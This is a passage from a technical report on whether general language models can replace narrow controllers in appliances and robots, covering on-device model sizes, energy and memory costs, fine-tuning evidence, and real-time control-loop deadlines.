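TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* points out that the model would need nearly 60 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization to 4 bits reduces this to 14.9 megabytes, still nearly twice the board's extra working memory. The developer's page for the model, *esp32-ai-tinystories*, explains that it fits by using a design from Google's Gemma 3n models. Most language models have a table with a row of numbers for each token in their vocabulary. Google's design adds another such row for every layer of the network. In this model, the added rows contain 32,768 tokens × 6 layers × 128 numbers, or 25.2 million parameters, 87% of the total. The chip never needs more than a few rows at a time, so this table can stay in flash.

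To write each token, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the latest token's six rows in flash, which amount to only about 450 bytes.
2. It runs the core of the network, about 556,000 parameters, and each layer makes use of its own row.
3. It compares the result with all 25,353 tokens that the model can produce, and picks the best match.

The chip produces 9.88 tokens a second. For each token, it reads the core and the table for the final comparison, about 3 megabytes in total, from the board's extra memory. This takes 95 milliseconds, an effective bandwidth of about 31 megabytes a second. At that rate, each token would take about half a second for a model of the same size that had to read every parameter, and 16 seconds for a conventional billion-parameter model, if it fit on the board.

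The large table improves the model less than its size suggests. slvDev compared the model with one that had the same core but no table, and found that the table lowered perplexity from 12.58 to 11.41. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible when a model predicts the next one. The benefit was even smaller with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Parameters that the chip only looks up need little computation, but they clearly improve the model less than parameters that take part in every calculation.

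The model, which slvDev trained from scratch on stories alone, can only write simple children's stories. It cannot answer questions or follow instructions, so it is a narrow model, though its file is unusually large for one.

Two similar projects are closer to what an appliance might need. slvDev's *esp32-ai-barista*, from August 2026, has 8.9 million parameters and answers questions about making espresso at about 14 words a second. It handles varied wording but can produce only 854 words and punctuation marks, with no digits, so it cannot invent a setting such as "grind 2 steps finer." *llmOS* has 2.85 million parameters and turns a sentence such as "if pin 1 goes high, turn off pin 2" into a rule that the board follows. Each does a single job in the supervisory layer. If they prove accurate enough, a manufacturer could give a coffee machine a conversational interface without a general model.

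### Measurements on larger hardware

Two studies from 2026 measured general models on more powerful machines. *HoliBench* (Chakrabarti, Sharma and Xiong, 2026) tested 20 models on seven machines, from a Raspberry Pi 5 to workstation graphics cards. The tasks included summarizing text, answering questions about pictures and forecasting from past readings. Each combination was run on 100 examples, one at a time, as a device would run them, and the study recorded accuracy, time and energy.

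Each machine drew about the same power whichever model it ran, so the energy per answer depended mostly on how long the answer took. On a workstation card, a 3-billion-parameter model classified a photograph in 0.15 seconds and used 31.2 joules. On the Jetson, it took 0.39 seconds but used only 14.7 joules.

Long answers used correspondingly more energy. One model that reasons in writing produced several hundred tokens before giving a one-word label, and used about ten times as much energy as others of its size. On the summarizing task, each additional point above roughly 80% of the accuracy scale took more than ten times as much energy as a point below that level. That favours modest models for simple jobs, though a designer still has to choose carefully, because equally accurate models differed by as much as 12-fold in energy use.

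Chakrabarti and colleagues also found that methods that save money in data centres can slow models down on a device. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, made every model they tried on the workstation card 1.8 to 16 times faster. But on the Jetson, it slowed down every model with 2 billion parameters or more, by up to 2.8 times. They think this is probably because vLLM does a lot of work to coordinate simultaneous requests, which is wasted when there is only one.

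Quantization always saves memory, but manufacturers cannot assume that it will make a model faster. With the software used in the tests, the processor had to convert the 4-bit numbers back to 16 bits for each calculation. Models with 4 billion parameters still ran more than twice as fast on a home graphics card, but models with fewer than a billion became slower, and one on the Jetson took nearly six times as long. Better software could probably remove much of this slowdown.

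The other study, by Khatib and colleagues, compared the same type of Jetson with a nearby server. They gave models of 1 to 7 billion parameters 1,531 multiple-choice questions and repeated each trial five times. The server's graphics card was fastest, followed by the Jetson and then the server's ordinary processor. The Jetson used the least energy. Its advantage may be larger than measured, because they measured the Jetson's energy use at the wall socket but left out the server's memory, fans and power supply. When they assumed that the network added 30 or 60 milliseconds to each of the server's tokens, the Jetson became a better choice for quick replies, but the server remained better where accuracy mattered more. Appliances' replies may be short enough that such delays matter little.

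These results apply more to robots than to household devices. The Jetson in both studies had 64 gigabytes of memory and costs more than most appliances. The models in *HoliBench* that come closest to fitting on an ordinary microcontroller take sensor data as input instead of text. Granite-TS, a general time-series model, has about 2 million parameters, which take up 2 megabytes at 8 bits each. It processes a batch of readings in one pass, whereas a language model has to read its parameters again for every word of an answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues ran Granite-TS only on larger machines, but by size alone it would fit in the extra memory of an ESP32-S3 board.

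### Energy and battery life

For a battery-powered device, the basic calculation is:

answers per charge = energy in the battery ÷ energy per answer

Suppose a video doorbell has a 20 watt-hour (72,000-joule) battery, and something moves in front of it 50 times a day. If a general model examined one picture each time and used 14.7 joules per picture, as on the Jetson, the battery would last 4,900 pictures, or 98 days. A narrow person detector on a microcontroller might draw a tenth of a watt for a tenth of a second, or 0.01 joules per picture. It would use half a joule a day, which would hardly affect the battery.

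In practice the general model would do much worse, because the *HoliBench* figure leaves out the power the computer draws while idle. If the doorbell's computer used 5 watts when idle, the battery would be flat in four hours. The designers would have to put the computer to sleep between pictures and have a small chip wake it when something moved. They would also have to either keep the large memory powered or reload the model from flash each time. Reloading 1.8 gigabytes at 300 megabytes a second would take six seconds, and a visitor might have left by then.

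Plug-in appliances have no battery to drain, but standby power still costs money. A model that draws five watts all year uses 44 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs the owner $6.60 a year, or $66 over ten years, for a model that is idle nearly all the time.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the component a general model needs most, and it became scarce in 2026, mainly because of orders for AI data centres. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for working memory and flash storage (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects supply to stay tight through 2027 and ease only in the second half of 2028, because new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

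The effect on phones is already large. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the forecast Gangwar describes, the average price rises 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Cheap phones are affected most. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects 285 million in 2026 and 180 million in 2027.

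Narrow controllers are largely unaffected by the memory-chip shortage because their few kilobytes of memory are part of the microcontroller. To put a billion-parameter model in a heater, a manufacturer would have to buy separate memory chips, competing with data centres for them. The shortage also slows adoption of models that run on the owner's phone instead, since households that keep an old phone or buy one with less memory may not be able to run them.

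The comparison with the 1970s does not hold during the current memory shortage. Processors spread into cheap products because chips kept getting cheaper, but the memory for a general model is getting more expensive even as the models improve. The shortage will end, perhaps before an appliance now in early design has been on sale for long.

### What fits in each class of device

The table shows roughly what a designer can fit into current hardware. The prices and power figures are approximate, and memory prices are still changing. For the larger machines, the model sizes assume 4.8 bits per parameter and leave some memory for other software. The average phone price is the August estimate from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

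| Device class | Price | Power when busy | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic microcontroller, 1 KB of working memory | Under $1 | A few hundredths of a watt | A formula or a table |
| Microcontroller with a few hundred KB | $2–5 | 0.1 W | Recognizers with up to a few hundred thousand parameters |
| ESP32-S3 with 8 MB of extra memory | $10 | 0.5 W | About 10 million parameters, or tens of millions if most stay in flash |
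| Very small computer with 512 MB | $15–20 | 1–3 W | Several hundred million parameters |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with 8 GB | $100–200 | 5–12 W | 3 billion parameters at reading speed, or 8 billion slowly |
| Phone with 8–12 GB | $581 on average | 3–8 W | 1–4 billion parameters alongside other apps |
| Jetson AGX Orin with 64 GB | $2,000 or more | 15–60 W | 8 billion parameters quickly, or 70 billion slowly |

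General language models become possible on devices with about 512 megabytes of memory. The smallest model that Chakrabarti and colleagues tested has 135 million parameters and needs about 80 megabytes. Models of this size can handle simple text but are far weaker than cloud models. Even the cheapest computer that could run one would add a lot to the unit cost of a water heater whose controller costs under a dollar.

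### A cloud call instead

A heater that is already on the home network could keep its small chip and send each request to a cloud model. Roodman and Bye found a price of $0.0004 for an exam question. At that price per request, ten requests a day would cost $1.46 a year, or $14.60 over ten years, about the price of the smallest computer in the table that can run a general language model. The cloud model would be much more capable, and the owner would not have to pay for a second computer's standby power, which at one watt would cost about $13 over the same ten years.

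If prices keep falling 4.7-fold a year, the total is only $1.86, because nearly all the spending comes in the first two years. That estimate may be too low. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies are selling at a loss, so part of the price decline is a subsidy from investors, which could end. The cost of answering exam questions is also an imperfect guide to the cost of household requests, which are easier but may include long instructions and a voice recording.

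The cost depends heavily on how often the device calls the model. A household that made 100 requests a day would pay $146 over ten years at constant prices. A control loop that called the cloud every ten seconds would make 3.2 million calls a year and cost about $1,260 a year, even if every answer arrived in time. Cloud models are therefore affordable for a water heater's supervisory layer but far too expensive for its control loop.

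The manufacturer buys a chip once and recovers the cost in the sale price, and the owner pays for its electricity. Cloud calls, by contrast, cost money for as long as the heater works, so the manufacturer has to build an uncertain future cost into the price, charge a subscription or eventually switch the feature off. It also needs staff to maintain the service and test a replacement whenever the cloud company retires a model. For a product that sells in small numbers, that work could easily cost more than the calls.

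## Fine-tuned general models against models trained for one task

A general model costs more to run in a device than a narrow controller, so a manufacturer needs a reason to choose it. It might be more accurate, or need fewer labelled examples of the task because it has already learned from broad data. Researchers test both possibilities by fine-tuning a pretrained model and comparing it with a model trained from scratch. Most of their evidence concerns models that interpret sensor readings, and some concerns the supervisory layer or the movements of robots. None of it concerns a control loop as simple as the water heater's.

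### Why pretraining helps, and why the help can run out

A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so to detect people it has to learn edges, textures and body shapes entirely from pictures labelled "person" or "no person". A pretrained network already responds to edges and shapes, so it only has to learn which combinations indicate a person. Its broader training data also include lighting, angles and backgrounds that the developer's pictures lack, so the fine-tuned network may work better in an unfamiliar room.

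This head start can disappear when there are enough labelled pictures, because the network trained from scratch then learns its own features, which may suit the task better. Pretraining on photographs probably helps little with a task as different as interpreting vibrations. A very small network may also lack the capacity to hold general features.

Which approach is more accurate can depend on the amount of labelled data. Suppose that with n labelled examples, a model trained from scratch has an error rate of 2n^(−0.5) and a fine-tuned model has an error rate of 0.5n^(−0.25). The fine-tuned model starts with a much lower error but improves more slowly as n grows, because what it learned before still partly constrains it.

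| Labelled examples | Error from scratch | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 25% |
| 64 | 25% | 17.7% |
| 256 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1,600 | 5% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 5% |

The curves cross where 2n^(−0.5) = 0.5n^(−0.25). Dividing both sides by 0.5n^(−0.5) gives n^(0.25) = 4, so n = 4⁴ = 256. Fine-tuning reaches a 25% error rate with 16 examples, while training from scratch needs 64. For a 5% error rate, training from scratch is better because it needs 1,600 examples instead of 10,000.

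The crossing point depends heavily on how well the pretraining suits the task. If less relevant pretraining doubled the fine-tuned model's error to n^(−0.25), the curves would cross at 16 examples. If better pretraining halved it to 0.25n^(−0.25), they would cross at 4,096. Developers therefore have to measure where the curves cross for their own task. They may never cross, since real curves sometimes only converge.

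### The limit with ideal models

McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* that the best possible general model can match, but not beat, the best possible single-task model on that model's own task. They treat a general model as a procedure that receives an input and a task and returns a probability for each possible label. The best such model returns the true probabilities, and a single-task model could return the same probabilities for its one task.

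The same holds if both models must meet the same restrictions, such as a size limit. Fixing the task turns any permitted general model into a permitted single-task model, so the single-task developer always has at least as many options.

A general model can also do worse because its instructions are incomplete. In an example from the paper, a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 7 days and, as a separate task, which will return within 30 days. If the instruction for both is "predict readmission", the right answer for a patient who returns on day 20 depends on the time window, which the model was not given. More training cannot remove this error. A model controlling a water heater would have the same problem if its instruction were to have hot water ready "in the morning".

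The framework covers models used without fine-tuning, but similar reasoning applies to fine-tuned ones. Training the same network from scratch could, in principle, reach any parameters that fine-tuning can. A general model's advantage must therefore come from needing less data, saving engineers' effort, or handling tasks for which nobody has built a model. These advantages can be large because developers have limited data and time.

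### Robot arms

The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute. The team pretrained general robot policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. A policy is a model that chooses a robot's actions from what its cameras and other sensors detect. Here, the policy predicts 1.6 seconds of hand and gripper positions at a time, and the robot carries out the first half before the policy runs again. The policy therefore works at a higher level than the control loops that drive the motors.

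The team fine-tuned the general policy on individual tasks and compared the resulting policies with ones of the same design trained from scratch on a single task. It ran each policy 50 times per task on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation. In the real-world trials, the team ran the policies in random order, and the person scoring each attempt did not know which policy was in control. Operators matched the scene to an image overlaid on the camera's view so that every policy had the same starting position.

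When the team combined the results for all tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better both in normal conditions and when something had changed, such as the objects or the robot station. Many of the individual tasks showed no detectable difference. These are the results for 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data:

| Conditions | Fine-tuned policy better | No detectable difference | Single-task policy better |
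|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Changed | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Some of the 12 ties may be real differences that went undetected, since 200 attempts per policy, with success rates around 50%, could easily miss a gap of less than about 10 percentage points. Even so, general pretraining clearly mattered much more when conditions changed. This is relevant to household products, because a manufacturer can collect demonstrations in a few test kitchens but has to sell products for use in thousands of different ones.

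The saving in data was more consistent. On five difficult simulated tasks that were not in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to do as well as policies trained from scratch. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them, which never completed the task. However, these savings come after the 1,700 hours of pretraining, so they are worthwhile only for a developer who can reuse the pretrained model for many tasks or start with someone else's.

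This success depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the general policy was worse than the single-task policies in three of eight real-world comparisons and no better in the other five. The Toyota team later found a mistake in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have contributed to the poor result. Fine-tuning also occasionally did harm. After fine-tuning on one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot failed to move from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

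The contents of the pretraining data also matter. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 general policies over 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. Adding pictures paired with text, and demonstrations from other kinds of robot, helped the policies handle changed conditions and unfamiliar tasks. Training on robot data alone weakened the underlying model's original understanding of pictures and language. A company that pretrains only on recordings from its own appliances might therefore end up with a less robust model than it hoped for.

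### DNA, satellite images and forecasts

Robot demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, which favours pretraining. Results from other fields have been less favourable to pretraining. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, compared foundation models for DNA sequences, satellite images and forecasting with models trained only on data from the target task. They suspected that earlier papers had made foundation models look good by comparing them with each other or with poorly tuned alternatives.

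For DNA and satellite images, Xu and colleagues built an automated process that took standard image-recognition networks and adjusted how wide an area each layer examined. It then tuned the training settings and trained the best candidate from scratch. For forecasting, they used autoregression, a statistical method that is about a century old. It predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

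next reading = c + a₁ × (latest reading) + a₂ × (the one before) + … + aₚ × (the reading p steps back)

Common software for choosing p, the number of past readings used, considers only values up to about five. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512 and used a graphics processor to make the fitting fast enough.

| Field | Best model trained on the task alone | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, 18 tasks (average score, higher is better) | 0.761 | 0.725 |
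| Satellite images, 9 tasks (average score, higher is better) | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks (average error, lower is better) | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The forecasting formula has at most 513 parameters, which would fit in about a kilobyte. The best foundation model had 5 million parameters and only a slightly lower error, while some of the others had hundreds of millions and did worse than the formula. The older software, which used only the last few readings, had an error of 0.896. A developer who replaced that software with a foundation model would have seen a large improvement, but could have gotten most of it from a longer formula.

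Scarce training data did not give the foundation models a general advantage either. When Xu and colleagues gave each method only 20% of the training data, one foundation model beat the task-specific approach in satellite imaging, one in forecasting, and two for DNA. The forecasting formula was competitive at short range even when they fitted it to only the 512 readings immediately before the forecast.

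These results are for 2024 models, and general forecasters have improved considerably since then. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5, both released in 2025, can forecast series they were not trained on. On GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, they have scored better than neural networks trained separately on each dataset, so the 2024 verdict on forecasting no longer holds in general. But both models have more than 100 million parameters, far too many for a microcontroller, and the lesson about weak comparisons still applies. Before paying for the memory to hold a general forecaster, an appliance maker should test how much better it is than a well-fitted formula on the appliance's own readings.

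### Cameras and small networks

Pretraining has its longest record of success in image recognition. Developers typically start with a network trained to sort about 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, then replace its final layer and fine-tune it. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) tests whether longer training can make up for starting from random weights. The test uses EfficientNet-B0, a network with a few million parameters, which is small for a phone but large for a microcontroller.

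| Image collection | Pretrained | From scratch, 20 passes | From scratch, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 78.1% | 57.4% | 60.5% |

Five times as much training closed only part of the gap. The gaps are much larger on the other two datasets, which have 500 training images per category, than on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000. This fits the idea that pretraining reduces the amount of training data a task needs. The Tiny ImageNet result probably overstates the benefit, because that dataset consists of shrunken ImageNet images, and the pretrained network had most likely already been trained on many of them. *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) reports gaps of 8 to 23 points on the same three datasets for a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small.

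The advantage fades in networks small enough for the cheapest chips. In *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) shrank the same two types of network in steps, down to about 17,000 parameters in the part that extracts features. They trained each size to find people or vehicles in colour pictures, starting either from parameters pretrained on ImageNet or from random ones, and then tested it on infrared pictures. Above roughly 100,000 parameters, pretraining generally helped, and it helped larger networks more. Below that, the difference varied unpredictably around zero.

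One test by Muralidharan and colleagues closely resembles how a real building product would be used. It took pictures from 30 overhead infrared cameras and tested the networks on cameras in a room they had not seen in training. Pretraining made no consistent difference at any size. They think this is because a new camera angle is a much smaller change than a switch from colour to infrared. A maker of ceiling-mounted occupancy sensors, which all look down on similar rooms, may therefore gain little from pretraining.

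Their results on how much data is needed are harder to interpret. In one experiment, even small pretrained networks reached their best performance with about half of the labelled pictures, while networks trained from scratch needed all of them to come close. Pretraining may therefore let a small network learn from fewer labelled pictures without making it much more accurate in the end.

A threshold of 100,000 parameters is only a rough guide, but it divides familiar device tasks quite neatly. The command-word recognizers that Bartoli and colleagues compared all have fewer parameters than this, while the standard person detector of Banbury and colleagues has more.

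### Synthetic pictures on two microcontrollers

Developers with few photographs can also make artificial ones, for example with a game engine, and train on these before the real ones. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, tested this on five networks of 61,000 to 2.3 million parameters that sorted pictures into six kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and forests. Yadav had 2,995 real photographs and 5,928 computer-generated pictures, and published the main tests and thresholds in advance.

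Adding the synthetic pictures to the full set of real photographs made no useful difference. The main network, which had 418,000 parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet, scored 89.8% with the synthetic pictures and 89.5% without them, a difference well within the range of chance. The smallest network scored slightly lower with them, at 76.1% instead of 76.5%.

When Yadav kept only a tenth of the photographs, about 270, the synthetic pictures raised the smallest network's score by 2.7 points on average over three runs. The main network still gained nothing. This looks like a small case of the crossing curves, but the explanation is unclear. The smallest network gained about as much when Yadav shuffled the labels on the synthetic pictures, so it cannot have been learning what a bathroom or a forest looks like from those labels. The extra training or the larger number of pictures may have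 helped.

Ordinary ImageNet pretraining had a far larger effect. It raised the scores of the four larger network versions by 16 to 28 points compared with starting from random weights, though longer training might have closed some of this gap. The breadth of the pretraining data also mattered. When Yadav pretrained the main network on a small subset of ImageNet containing 9,469 pictures in ten categories, its final score fell from 89.5% to 72.4%.

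These networks ran on two cheap microcontrollers, the ESP32-S3 and the Raspberry Pi Pico's RP2040, although the largest ones did not fit on the Pico. On the ESP32-S3, the main network used the same time and energy per picture with or without pretraining, because pretraining changes the values of a network's parameters but not their number.

After fine-tuning, the network can output only six scene labels, so it is a narrow controller even though it was pretrained on broad data. A manufacturer can therefore get much of the benefit of general pretraining at design time and still ship a small device with almost no capability beyond its task. This makes good fine-tuning results in image recognition weak evidence that general models will end up inside products.

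Chip limits also affect which pretrained networks a manufacturer can use. Many large vision foundation models are transformers, which move a lot of data to and from memory. Le, Le and Vo (2026) explain in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* that older AI accelerators such as Nvidia's Jetson Nano either run short of memory bandwidth with these networks or do not support all their operations. Developers for such hardware mostly have to start from older, lighter designs, even if heavier ones are more accurate.

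### Turning requests into commands

In the supervisory layer, a language model usually acts through tool calling. It writes a short structured text that names a function and its values, such as "set target temperature" and "60", and ordinary software carries out the command. The software cannot read the text unless the format is exactly right.

In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them for the task. They wrote 100 requests for five imaginary tools, including a weather service and a to-do list. The test was easy because each request named the right tool and listed every value, so the models mainly had to copy these into JSON, a standard format for structured data. Each model answered every request twice, first always choosing the most likely next token and then choosing with some randomness.

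Only 5 of the 1,000 raw replies were valid JSON. Most other usable replies contained a valid command surrounded by explanations or formatting marks, so the researchers wrote a program to extract it. With this program, the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 79% of the requests right. The 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 72% when generating replies without randomness but only 32% with it. The other three models never exceeded 7%.

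A water heater that received ten requests a day and misread 21% of them would fail about twice a day, which few owners would tolerate. But most of the failures in the test were formatting errors. Of 658 failed replies, 588 contained no command the program could extract, and only 3 failed because a value was wrong. When Qwen2.5-1.5B ran without randomness, every command the program could extract was completely correct, but the model failed all 20 weather requests because of formatting errors.

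Manufacturers can prevent many such errors by restricting the model at each step to tokens that fit the required format. The five models also date from 2023 and 2024, and Shahriar and Mastoi did not use the special input layouts that some of them expect. Newer small models would probably do considerably better. The results show the risk of putting an untuned model straight into a product, but they are weak evidence of how well a model of this size can perform at its best.

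Fine-tuning for a specific task can greatly improve a small general model. TinyLlama, one of the models that scored between 0 and 7% in Shahriar and Mastoi's tests, is also the base of TinyAgent, a 2024 system that operates a Mac computer through 16 functions. Fine-tuning on examples of such requests raised its success rate from about 13% to about 79%, similar to that of GPT-4 Turbo, a far larger model. The tests were different, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to attribute to chance. Shahriar and Mastoi also mention Octopus, a set of models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that were trained on 30,000 example calls and used a filter to reduce formatting errors.

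An appliance maker would learn more from comparing a tuned general model with something like *llmOS*, the tiny model that turns sentences into rules. With only a dozen functions to choose from, the tiny model might be good enough. The general model should handle unusual wording better, because it was trained on far more text than any manufacturer could collect for one product.

### How this applies to device tasks

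How much a manufacturer gains from needing less data depends on how many units it sells. Collecting and labelling data is a one-time cost, while any extra memory for a general model adds to the cost of every device. Suppose a recognizer trained from scratch needs 20,000 more labelled recordings than a fine-tuned general model, at 50 cents each, or $10,000 in total. If the general model needs $5 more hardware in each device, training from scratch is cheaper for any product that sells more than 2,000 units. Where the pretrained network is no larger than the alternative, as in Yadav's experiments, it needs no extra memory, so the manufacturer might as well use pretraining wherever it helps.

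Pretraining would save almost nothing for temperature control in a water heater, because an engineer can choose the gains of a PID formula with a few measurements and no labelled data. Training from scratch also works better for recognising wake words and short lists of commands, since public recordings are plentiful and the networks are tiny. The same is probably true of predicting when a household will need hot water, at least until a general forecaster clearly beats a fitted formula on that kind of data.

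Pretraining is likely to help some camera tasks more than others. A ceiling sensor that counts people captures much the same scene wherever it is installed, so training from scratch may be enough. A refrigerator camera has to recognize hundreds of foods in any position, with few labelled pictures of each to train on, so it should benefit greatly from starting with a pretrained model. The finished product could still be a fairly small model that only recognizes food.

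Fine-tuning looks well suited to rare faults, because a manufacturer may have only a handful of recordings of a failing pump or bearing. Models pretrained on vibration data are fairly new, so there is less evidence for this use. Xu and colleagues' experience suggests comparing these models with a carefully tuned simple method before believing claims of large gains.

The case for general models is strongest for household robots and free-form requests. Household robots need expensive demonstrations and have to work in homes their developers never saw, and the Toyota team's fine-tuned policies did best under these conditions. For free-form requests, the advantage is breadth, because a manufacturer that collects thousands of examples of people asking for hot water at seven will still have no examples of the requests it didn't anticipate.

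## Whether a general model can run a real-time control loop

A model that understands unusual requests may still be too slow to control hardware directly. People will wait a second or two for a reply, but many control loops need a new command every few thousandths of a second. Most of the evidence below comes from drones and humanoid robots, where control loops are fast and researchers have already tried replacing them with neural networks.

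### Deadlines, jitter and worst-case execution time

In a real-time system, every response has a deadline, which for a control loop is normally the end of the current cycle. A loop that runs 500 times a second (500 Hz) has 2 milliseconds to read the sensors, compute a command and send it. 500 Hz is a realistic rate for a small aircraft. *REFLEX* (2026), a study of drones that recover from collisions, mentions a 5,000-parameter network that flies the palm-sized Crazyflie drone at that rate.

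A correct command that arrives late can do harm. Suppose a gust starts tipping a drone to the right at 100 degrees a second. A controller that responds within 2 milliseconds starts correcting when the drone has tilted by 0.2 degrees, while one that takes 100 milliseconds starts at 10 degrees. Because the slower controller is working from old readings, it also keeps correcting for 100 milliseconds after the drone is level again. This tips the drone to the left, and each swing can be wider than the last.

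Jitter is variation in the timing of the cycles. The derivative term in the water heater's PID formula uses the difference between two temperature readings that should be ten seconds apart. If the second reading came ten seconds late, the water would have had twice as long to warm up, and the calculated rate of warming would be twice the actual rate.

Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a particular chip, whatever its input. Engineers must plan for this time instead of the average. A controller running at 500 Hz has 2 milliseconds to finish each cycle. If it usually takes 1 millisecond but takes 5 milliseconds once in every 10,000 cycles, it would miss a deadline every 20 seconds.

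Small neural networks can meet such requirements because they do the same calculations in every cycle. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, timed forty of them on a 128-megahertz microcontroller. The networks balanced a pole on a cart or flew a four-rotor drone at 50 or 100 Hz. They needed 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and took 10 to 259 microseconds per command, less than 2.6% of the cycle. Jitter stayed below 0.025 microseconds, about three ticks of the chip's clock.

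A language model's execution time depends on the length of its output. A manufacturer can limit that length, but the model may then stop before producing a usable command.

### Fifty cycles for one token

The story-writing model that slvDev ran on a $10 microcontroller produces about 10 tokens a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. A 500 Hz control loop completes 50 cycles in that time. A command usually takes more than one token. At this rate, a model that needed 12 tokens to write the speeds of four motors would take 1.2 seconds, or 600 cycles.

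Better hardware narrows the gap but is expensive. To produce one token in every cycle of a 500 Hz loop, a computer would have to read all 1.8 gigabytes of a 3-billion-parameter model 500 times a second. That is 900 gigabytes a second, more than four times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin.

Models designed for robots save time by producing numbers directly, often for many future moments at once, as the Toyota team's policies do. A model that took 100 milliseconds could produce 50 commands in one batch and keep up with a 500 Hz loop on average. But all 50 would depend on the same sensor reading. If a gust struck just after that reading, the drone might take almost 200 milliseconds to respond, because the next reading would come about 100 milliseconds later and the calculation would take another 100.

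Researchers are making these models faster. A Peking University team raised the control rate of large robot models on a Jetson Orin 8.66-fold, according to 机器之心's *让VLA真正跑上机器人* (2026). *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times* (McLeod, 2026) describes a method in which the model computes its next actions while the robot is still moving. A tenfold improvement would reduce a 100-millisecond delay to 10 milliseconds, which is still five cycles of a 500 Hz control loop.

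Some loops are already slow enough for a language model. The water heater's loop runs every ten seconds, long enough for slvDev's chip to produce about 100 tokens. Speed therefore does not rule out a language model for this job, though the cost, the risk of mistakes and the lack of benefit still count against it. Other appliance loops are much faster. The electronics that drive a washing machine's motor may adjust its current 10,000 times a second, or about 1,000 times in the 100 milliseconds the chip takes to produce one token.

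### A slow model that guides a fast one

The usual remedy is to let a slow general model choose the targets and a fast narrow loop reach them. The humanoid robots made by the American company Figure work this way. Figure's *Helix*, from February 2025, describes a system with two networks, each on its own graphics processor inside the robot:

1. A 7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on pictures and text from the internet, looks at the scene and the user's instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses what the robot should do into a list of numbers and puts this in shared memory.
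2. An 80-million-parameter network reads the latest list, along with new camera images and joint positions, and sets targets for the hands, head and torso 200 times a second.

The fast network runs 22 to 29 cycles for each update from the slow one, without waiting for the next update. If an object slips, the fast network can respond within a few milliseconds, while the slower general model is still processing an older image. Figure trained the two networks with the same delay between them as in the robot, so the fast one learned to work with slightly outdated guidance.

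In January 2026 Figure added a third layer, which its *Introducing Helix 02* describes as a 10-million-parameter network that handles balance and coordination at 1,000 Hz, following joint targets from the 200 Hz network. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company showed a robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher in four minutes without help, but gave no error rate or number of attempts, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out. In September, 东方财富网's *具身智能短板补齐？* (2026) reported that Figure had released a newer version, Helix 2.5, which the company says can do housework in unfamiliar places without extra training.

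If Figure's account is right, a neural network has displaced a large body of narrow code in the control loop. But that network is about 700 times smaller than the model that interprets instructions in the original Helix, and it only controls the body's movement. The general model took over work in the supervisory layer.

Drone researchers divide the work in much the same way even without a general model. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy runs at 50 Hz on a Jetson computer, above a conventional controller running at 200 Hz. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the policy on a computer off the aircraft, which sends the desired thrust and turning rates to PID controllers on board.

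### RAPTOR's training method

A general controller can also be small enough to run the fast loop itself. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one policy with 2,084 parameters that flew ten different quadrotors without retuning. The smallest command-word recognizer that Bartoli and colleagues compared has more than twice as many parameters.

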